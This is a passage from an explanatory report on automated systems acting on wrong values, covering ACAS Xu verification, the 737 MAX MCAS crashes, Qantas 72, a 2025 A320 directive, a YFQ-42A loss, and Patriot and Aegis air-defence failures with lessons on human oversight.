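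Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Their result doesn't contradict the Reluplex proofs, because nobody had proved the most important property, that an aircraft following the advice would not collide. The finding applies to an early prototype, so it doesn't show that current versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

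Analysis of the whole loop can also produce positive results. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2019 study that proved avoidance properties for simplified, open-source versions of the system. They also cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods that found none both complete and able to handle large problems.

### Safety nets

Christensen and colleagues' own paper, from August 2026, takes a simpler approach. They run the network on every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong in a separate correction table. In flight, the software checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. At the original table's entries, a poor network is therefore as safe as a good one, though it needs a longer correction table.

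They tested this on the open-source versions. The horizontal system has about 2.15 million entries, and its networks were right on 99.65% of them, leaving about 7,500 to correct. The vertical system has about 36.5 million entries, and its networks were right on 97.77%, leaving about 810,000. With their corrections, the two systems take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, so both would fit in the 512-megabyte computer. A full version of ACAS Xu would be much larger, with some 1.2 billion situations. The simplified horizontal system assumes, for instance, that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and each of its networks covers about 54,000 situations.

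The guarantee also applies only at the table's entries. Real encounters fall between them, and the software rounds each one to the nearest entry. The horizontal table has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, nine degrees apart if evenly spaced. An aircraft 20,000 feet away could then be almost 1,600 feet to one side of where the software places it. Interpolating between entries, as is done with the original tables, reduces this problem. Other researchers proved a guarantee over continuous regions for an earlier safety net, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave such a proof for their own system to future work.

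### Whether the specification is right

Christensen and colleagues describe their system's outputs as "100% correct", meaning that the outputs match the table. Engineers call this verification, which is checking that software meets its specification. Validation is the separate question of whether the specification meets the need. The table could be wrong if, for example, the model behind it was based on a drone starting to turn within two seconds, but a slow radio link makes the drone take six. The safety net would then reproduce the table's wrong advice.

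Image recognition has no such table to check against. The number of possible grey images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 120,000 digits, so nobody can write down the correct answer for each image. In practice, the labelled training pictures serve as the specification, and any gap in them is also a gap in the specification. The Air Force program arguably met its specification, which covered missiles seen from an oblique angle. This is a reasonable way to read Simpson's remark that the algorithm was not at fault.

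For collision avoidance, engineers can validate the table by running the whole system through simulated encounters and measuring how close the aircraft come to each other. Valentin and colleagues say that efficiently searching such simulations for failures has been an important part of the safety case for ACAS X. The search can find flaws in the table because it measures separation, not agreement with the table. But it still depends on which encounters the engineers choose to simulate. Christensen and colleagues assume airspace in which every aircraft broadcasts its position. If an aircraft's transmitter has failed, the software will not receive that aircraft's position, yet every advisory the software issues may still match the table.

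## Accident investigations: flight control software that acted on wrong values

Software that matches its specification will still do the wrong thing if it works from a wrong value. Four aircraft cases illustrate this: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an Airbus A330 accident in 2008, an Airbus A320 incident in 2025, and the loss of an uncrewed fighter in 2026. As far as the public record shows, all the software involved was conventional, so the cases are evidence about delegation and oversight more than about machine learning.

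### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner first certified in 1967. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing found the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing, and if it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

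Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like earlier 737s that pilots of those aircraft would need no simulator training.

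The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. If that sensor is accurate, MCAS stops pushing the nose down once the angle is low enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 12° and the aircraft reaches 14°. MCAS lowers the nose until the reading falls below 12°, then returns the stabiliser to its original position. If the sensor reads 20° too high, an aircraft flying safely at 4° produces a reading of 24°. MCAS pushes the nose down, but the reading stays above the threshold until the true angle is below −8°.

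Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

### More authority under the same rating

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise it for low speeds, where the air pushes less hard on the tail and the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5°.

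Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force at once, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. According to Business Jet Traveler, federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to this condition within four seconds.

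The higher limit made safety depend much more on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. On the accident flights, the first activations lasted nine or ten seconds. If the stabiliser takes ten seconds to move 2.5°, a pilot who responds within four seconds has to correct at most 1°, while one who takes ten has to correct all 2.5°. Under the original limit, the stabiliser would have stopped at 0.6° after two or three seconds, however long the pilot took to respond.

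The chance of a crash is roughly the chance of a false activation multiplied by the chance that the crew fails to control it. If a false activation occurred once in a million flight hours and one crew in ten failed to control it, there would be one crash per 10 million hours. That is a hundred times the usual civil limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in a thousand could fail.

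### Where engineers could have caught it

Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption as early as 2012. In a flight simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended activation, and called the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that six internal documents noted this over several years, but that Boeing never told its customers or the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The rules did not require Boeing to tell them. One slow response doesn't show how long a typical crew would take, but it should have raised doubts about a design that needed almost every crew to respond promptly.

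These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after receiving about 600,000 pages of records. The FAA delegates part of certification to authorised employees of the manufacturer. According to passages quoted by AirInsight, four of those employees at Boeing knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, one such employee had agreed to a decision not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", because Boeing feared extra costs and more certification and training work.

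The 2016 change gave Boeing a second opportunity to assess the hazard. NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated it in a simulator after the change and that the rating stayed the same. However, KNKT found that Boeing had simulated an unintended activation only up to 0.6°, never to 2.5°. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement. But if a pilot restores only 2° of each 2.5° MCAS movement, the stabiliser is 2.5° out of position after five rounds and 5° after ten.

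The simulator tests also left out the sensor fault. Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser directly, so the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, with nothing else wrong. In a real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, a noisy stall warning that vibrates the control column, and makes the two pilots' displays show different airspeeds and altitudes. The engineers had tested whether pilots could handle the stabiliser movement without testing whether they could recognise it among these other alarms.

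Because the rating was only "major", Boeing did not have to produce a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to everything that could cause it. A fault tree for unintended nose-down trim would probably have shown that one bad sensor was enough. The reasoning was circular, since the rating was based on the assumption that pilots would cope and also exempted Boeing from the analysis most likely to challenge that assumption.

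Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. An alert that should have warned them when the two sensors' readings disagreed did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet, although it was certified as standard equipment.

### The Lion Air crash

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, which had shown intermittent speed and altitude faults for two days. The replacement was misaligned by about 21°. A proper installation test should have revealed this, since the same test detected a 33° misalignment when investigators later tried it. The engineer said the test result had been satisfactory, but he had not recorded the readings, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft.

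On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker started just after takeoff and continued for about 96 minutes. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. He was free to watch, like the laboratory volunteers who monitored well when they had no other task. The captain radioed an urgency message. More than two minutes later, after several automatic movements, he used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. He later switched it back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again for the rest of the flight.

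After landing, he reported the disagreeing displays, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The manager on duty thought the problem was a routine fault. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, after the aircraft had crashed. KNKT concluded that the earlier flight had been a serious incident that required investigation.

The next crew took off on 29 October as Lion Air flight 610, with the left sensor still reading about 20° too high. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. They reversed the movement, but MCAS activated again five seconds later. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, but then retracted them. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots countered each movement but only partly reversed the last few. The aircraft dived into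 the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

### The Ethiopian Airlines crash

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Boeing began changing the software. Boeing and the FAA judged the remaining risk too low to justify further action in the meantime. In January 2019 an FAA office began reviewing MCAS. Its draft implied that assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020). FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

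Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. According to the NTSB, which relies on the preliminary investigation, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° shortly after takeoff, about 59° above the right one. A range check could have rejected that reading as implausible for an airliner climbing away from a runway. The 20° error on the Lion Air flight was less extreme, but comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error on either flight.

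MCAS activated for nine seconds after the flaps came up. The captain partly countered it, then fully countered a second activation, and the crew apparently moved the switches to cutout. But the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim movements, which suggests they had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

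Pilots and mechanics also contributed. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. The crew on the evening before the first crash had landed safely, so crews could survive the fault, but it wasn't reasonable to rely on them to do so. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and the NTSB points to the accepted principle that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

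Boeing says that MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. None of these changes required new technology. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the original certification complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the regulations needed repair.

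### Qantas Flight 72

A comparison between sensors can also fail, as it did on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. According to the Australian investigators' final report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), three separate units each supplied air data, including the angle of attack, to the flight control computers. The computers compared the three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed too much from the others, the computers ignored the new data and held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds.

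This filter could handle almost any brief error. But if one false spike triggered the 1.2-second hold and another arrived just as the hold ended, the filter could accept the second spike. Suppose the first unit gives a false 50° while the other two correctly give 2°. The average of the first two is 26°, which looks like a severe stall. The median of all three is still 2°, so the computers had enough information to ignore the faulty unit, but their rule for combining the readings did not always do so.

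The first unit began to produce spikes at 12:40 local time, probably by labelling one measurement as another. For example, other computers might receive an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The unit marked the false air data as valid and sent no relevant fault message. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

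The ATSB judged the pilots' response timely and appropriate. They could not have reacted in time to prevent the first pitch-down, and Airbus issued a procedure for this fault only after the accident. The same unit had produced the same kind of spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006, without a pitch-down. When Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, its engineers used peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests. These did not reveal the gap because nobody had fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit would do.

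Still, the A330 filter was much more robust than the original MCAS logic. It caused only one known accident in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Investigators classed the effect as "hazardous", and the observed rate is within the usual limit for that class of one occurrence per 10 million flight hours. But a single event is too little data to confirm that the true rate met the limit. It shows with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one per 6 million hours, and Airbus redesigned the filter anyway.

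### The A320 action of November 2025

After an A320 pitched down without a command from the crew, the European regulator, EASA, issued an order on 28 November 2025 requiring airlines to replace or modify certain flight control computers on A320-family aircraft before their next flight. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) links the order to a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark on 30 October, during which the aircraft descended for several seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

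Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) attributes the problem to one type of elevator and aileron computer, ELAC B, running software version L104, which it describes as a combination vulnerable to solar flares. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reports that intense solar radiation was believed to have corrupted data in the computers. Energetic particles can do this by changing a stored 0 to a 1. If this happens to the most significant bit of a 16-bit number, the value changes by 32,768.

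EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, is more cautious. It still calls the computer malfunction a "possible contributing factor", citing a preliminary assessment by Airbus, and mentions neither solar flares nor corrupted data. It confirms that an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, exceed what the aircraft's structure can withstand.

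The main remedy was to go back to the previous software version, L103+. An aircraft's service record under one version therefore didn't guarantee that the next would be safe, as the theory of software testing predicts. Using the same software across a fleet exposed every affected aircraft to the same weakness, but it also meant that the same correction worked for many of them once Airbus had identified the problem. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) puts the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, at three hours' work each. Some older aircraft elsewhere reportedly needed new hardware.

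### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' uncrewed fighter, crashed shortly after takeoff from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Flight tests resumed about six weeks after the crash, following a software change.

This account comes from the company, which says that the Air Force took part in the review. Defense One (2026) also describes a joint investigation, but the Air Force does not appear to have published its own report. The company has not said whether the autopilot received a wrong figure, used a wrong formula or contained a coding error. It also has not said what warnings appeared or whether anyone on the ground had time to intervene.

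An autopilot needs the weight to work out how much lift to ask for, and the centre of gravity to work out how strongly the aircraft will respond to its controls. When a gust raises the nose, it adds some lift, ΔL. In a stable aircraft this acts at a distance d behind the centre of gravity and produces a restoring torque of

ΔL × d

If the autopilot uses 20 centimetres for d and the true distance is 10, the aircraft has only half the expected resistance to being turned. The autopilot's corrections will then be about twice as strong as they should be, and the aircraft may swing past the intended attitude. This can happen even if every sensor is accurate, because the error is in the autopilot's model of the aircraft. It is not known whether this happened to the YFQ-42A.

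Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design for this aircraft. The YFQ-42A had first flown only in August 2025, and new software may well have faults that a short test programme hasn't yet revealed. For example, a fault that appears on one flight in 50 has a 36% chance of not appearing in the first 50 flights. Test flights are meant to find such faults, and losing an uncrewed prototype over a desert does far less harm than losing an airliner.

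### Comparing the four

| | 737 MAX | Qantas 72 | A320, 2025 | YFQ-42A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Angle of attack from one sensor | Spikes from one of three air data units | Data in a flight control computer, reportedly corrupted | Weight and centre of gravity |
| Software's authority | Repeated stabiliser movements of up to 2.5° | Full control of pitch | Control of the elevator | Full flight control |
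| Alarm | Many, but none that identified the cause | Many, mostly spurious | None described by EASA | Not published |
| Time to react | Seconds per activation, minutes overall | Under two seconds once the pitch-down began | Several seconds | Not published |
| Prior warning | Simulator test in 2012, then the flight before the first crash | Same fault in 2006, without a pitch-down | None published | None published |

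In the two Boeing crashes and on Qantas 72, the pilots heard and saw plenty of alarms, but the cause was hidden from them. In the Boeing crashes, a sensor fault produced a stall warning and speed and altitude readings that disagreed, which drew attention away from the stabiliser. More alarms alone would probably not have helped. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require aircraft to have tools that help crews find the main fault and show them what to do first.

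The failures were much harder to notice during design. Boeing's safety assessment looked normal to those who relied on it, and so did the A330's for about 16 years. Reviewers can benefit from injecting faults where they would actually begin. Feeding a false reading into a 737 MAX simulator would have produced both the nose-down movements and the alarms. On the A330, a test program that varied the timing of false spikes might have revealed the 1.2-second gap.

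How much a human supervisor can help also depends on the time available to react. The MAX crews had minutes, so clearer information, better training or a simpler way to turn MCAS off might have saved them. The Qantas pilots could not have stopped a two-second command, whatever their training. In such cases the design has to provide the protection, including independent automatic limits such as the ground collision avoidance systems on some fighters.

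### The long-run safety record

Airline accident rates have fallen over the long run while automation has grown. Even the House committee, in a report highly critical of Boeing and the FAA, refers to "significant advances in aviation safety over the last two decades". This trend is the best reason not to treat these accidents as a case for less automation.

Accident reports also overrepresent automation's failures, because a crash that automation prevents usually goes unreported. Suppose an airline industry would have 100 crashes in some period without automation, and that automation prevents 90 of them but causes five new ones. Investigators will then examine 15 crashes and find automation at fault in a third of them. Someone who reads only their reports could easily conclude that automation is a serious danger, even though it has reduced crashes by 85%.

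Giving control back to the pilots isn't always safer either. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, another A330. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft they could have kept flying. The NTSB notes that French investigators found the crew could not quickly diagnose the problem from the sequence of failure messages.

The falling accident rate doesn't show how much automation has improved safety, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and pilot training improved in the same decades. A new design can also be dangerous even when the average accident rate is low. The Boeing 737 MAX had its first fatal crash 17 months after entering service and its second less than five months later.

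The number of accidents understates how often software acts on wrong values, because dangerous flights that end safely often receive little attention. This happened with the Lion Air flight to Jakarta. If investigators had examined it before the aircraft flew again, they would probably have found the misaligned sensor, and perhaps the weakness in MCAS.

Civil aviation also owes much of its safety record to finding such faults and correcting them across whole fleets. Airliners carry flight recorders, independent agencies publish their findings, and regulators can order operators to modify thousands of aircraft before their next flight. That record may depend on those institutions as much as on the automation, so armed forces that investigate less openly cannot expect the same results from similar software.

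## Military inquiries: automated air defence and wrong engagements

Armed forces have investigated failures in automated air defence for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the Army's Patriot missile system, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Phalanx gun among weapons that have long been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. The software in these cases was conventional, as far as the public record shows. Such software can fail to respond to a real missile or classify a friendly aircraft as an enemy, and Patriot has done both.

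### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot battery at Dhahran was working but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

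When the radar detects an object that could be a Scud, the software predicts where the object will be next and searches only that area, called the range gate. If the object is there, the software confirms it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer had to multiply by 0.1 to get seconds.

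Binary numbers can't express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals can't express one third. Patriot's 24-bit registers cut the number short. The size of the error matches a stored value of 838,860/8,388,608, which is too small by about 0.0000000954. GAO does not give the error for a single tenth of a second, but this figure reproduces its totals. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and 100 hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second:

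3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The range gate moves by this error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO calculated the effect for a Scud:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot officials said the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which GAO calculated would happen after about 20 hours.

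The prediction depends only on the short interval between two radar detections, so an error in the total running time would almost cancel out if it affected both times equally. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that the errors did not cancel because programmers had improved the conversion in some parts of the code but not in others.

The original software was adequate for Patriot's intended use. Engineers had designed the system to move often, run for only a few hours at each site, and shoot at aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. After four hours, the clock error would shift the gate for such an aircraft by only about nine metres. But in Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place, ran for days, and faced much faster targets.

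The Army had enough information to predict the failure two weeks beforehand. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work this out. They assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Corrected software, released on 16 February, reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

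The Israelis found the problem because they had attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had decided against recorders for fear that they might shut the system down.

GAO does not describe what the battery's crew saw or mention an alarm. The range gate discards everything outside it, so a misplaced gate would discard the real target. Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, a newsgroup post about an Aviation Week article, reported that the system did not display the Scud. This is weak evidence, partly because the post attributes the failure to the Scud's unusual speed and not to the clock. If the report is right, the crew's screens showed no sign that anything was wrong. Even with a correct clock, the battery might have fired and missed, since Patriot's success rate in that war is disputed.

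### Two aircraft mistaken for missiles

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes several safeguards that failed.

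The software recognised missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough for the descending Tornado to meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower.

The next safeguard was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a radio query. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The ground crew had checked the equipment before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches, but some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

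This was a silent failure for both crews. The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had stopped replying, and the Patriot crew received no reply, which is what they would expect from a missile.

With a wider view of the airspace, the crew might have corrected the mistake, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working on its own, not that the software fired by itself.

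The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, not on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

In early April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's internal work on keeping Patriot operators vigilant after the two shootdowns. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave people a chance to check each target again.

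Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers readied, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched with its own seeker, found no missile, and hit the F/A-18. Hawley believes the director either did not know that the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. Because of the added safeguard, readying the launchers had caused one to fire, the kind of unforeseen interaction that Perrow described.

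Hawley does not say how many seconds the director had. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, confirms in its public summary that the system classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile. The board warns that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If IFF failed on 1% of flights (an invented figure), about 410 friendly flights would give no reply, compared with nine missiles, so the lack of a reply would be poor evidence that a track was hostile. The board said that encrypted IFF performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had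 fixed it.

The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

Tighter human control would have put some of that protection at risk. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to wait for authorisation, and that the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

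### How crews came to trust Patriot

Hawley traces the problem to a 1970s decision to adapt Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had few friendly objects to confuse with its targets, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated mistakes. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are harder to classify. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

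Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use it. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 war. The Army was very pleased with the system afterwards, despite Dhahran and anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then shortened training and used less experienced crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automated command and control, but his warnings had no effect.

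Hawley blames the crews' lack of vigilance partly on superiors who told them to trust the system and on Army certification that used "rote drills", which rewarded correct procedure more than judgment. General Michael Vane, an Army commander, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably, which agrees with the laboratory findings on complacency. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

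He makes three recommendations:

- Users should accept that the system makes mistakes and learn from experience when they can rely on it. Trust earned in one situation should not carry over automatically to another.
- Crews need long, hands-on training with difficult cases, and enough time in the job to become experts.
- Developers should test how people and software work together while the design can still change. Hawley says the Pentagon usually leaves most such evaluation until development is almost finished.

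Hawley does not oppose automation, and says that a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. His account is partly a personal history, and his warnings had gone unheeded, so he may see the shootdowns as more predictable than they were. He admits that specialists like him can predict what kinds of error will happen much better than they can predict when or how often.

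The Army added checks on engagement decisions, and trainers now teach crews how to question the software's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that crews did not stay in the job long enough.

### The Vincennes and the case for more human control

The Defense Science Board understandably responded to the Patriot cases by recommending more operator involvement and control, but people were firmly in control during an earlier disaster.

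On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter, and several believed it was descending towards the ship.

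The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with recordings from the ship's Aegis system. The recordings showed that the airliner had climbed steadily inside a civil air corridor while transmitting a civil code. One operator had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data.

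The displays gave the altitude as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a display that would show this directly.

This case is strong evidence that more human control is not always safer. The captain decided to fire, and the system had measured the airliner's altitude correctly. But the ship would not necessarily have done better in automatic mode, because the crew had labelled the airliner as hostile, and an automatic engagement that relied on that label could have killed the same people.

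A program that compared the crew's reports with the radar data would have been more useful. Suppose an operator reports that an aircraft is descending while its recorded altitude rises from 9,000 to 11,000 feet. Software could detect the contradiction at once and alert the captain. This resembles run-time assurance, except that the software checks the operator. Such a program needs accurate data, so it would have helped on the Vincennes but not at Dhahran, where the clock was wrong.

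*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines Iran Air 655 alongside the Patriot shootdowns and two other airliner losses, Malaysia Airlines flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine Airlines flight 752 in 2020. Human control can fail in several ways, and a rule requiring a person to approve each shot addresses only some of them.

### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser fired on friendly aircraft. USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit and were rescued. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

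The Navy published its investigation a year later. In the official summary, included in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the carrier group, and crew members' failure to challenge or support one another forcefully enough. The investigation report mentions faulty equipment, but the summary does not.

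The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the report's finding that the ship's IFF had several intermittent faults, such as showing out-of-date information. The operators on duty did not know it wasn't working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that they had taken over at a shift change while the jets were returning. Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours earlier that evening.

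The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

The investigators still held the captain responsible. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented it, and Task & Purpose quotes their finding that operators across the carrier group had enough information and time to do so. After the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The order would have had to come within about a minute to prevent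 the second launch.

A naval officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other types of ship too. Another said that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The investigation doesn't suggest that the software would have caused the shootdown without the human mistakes.

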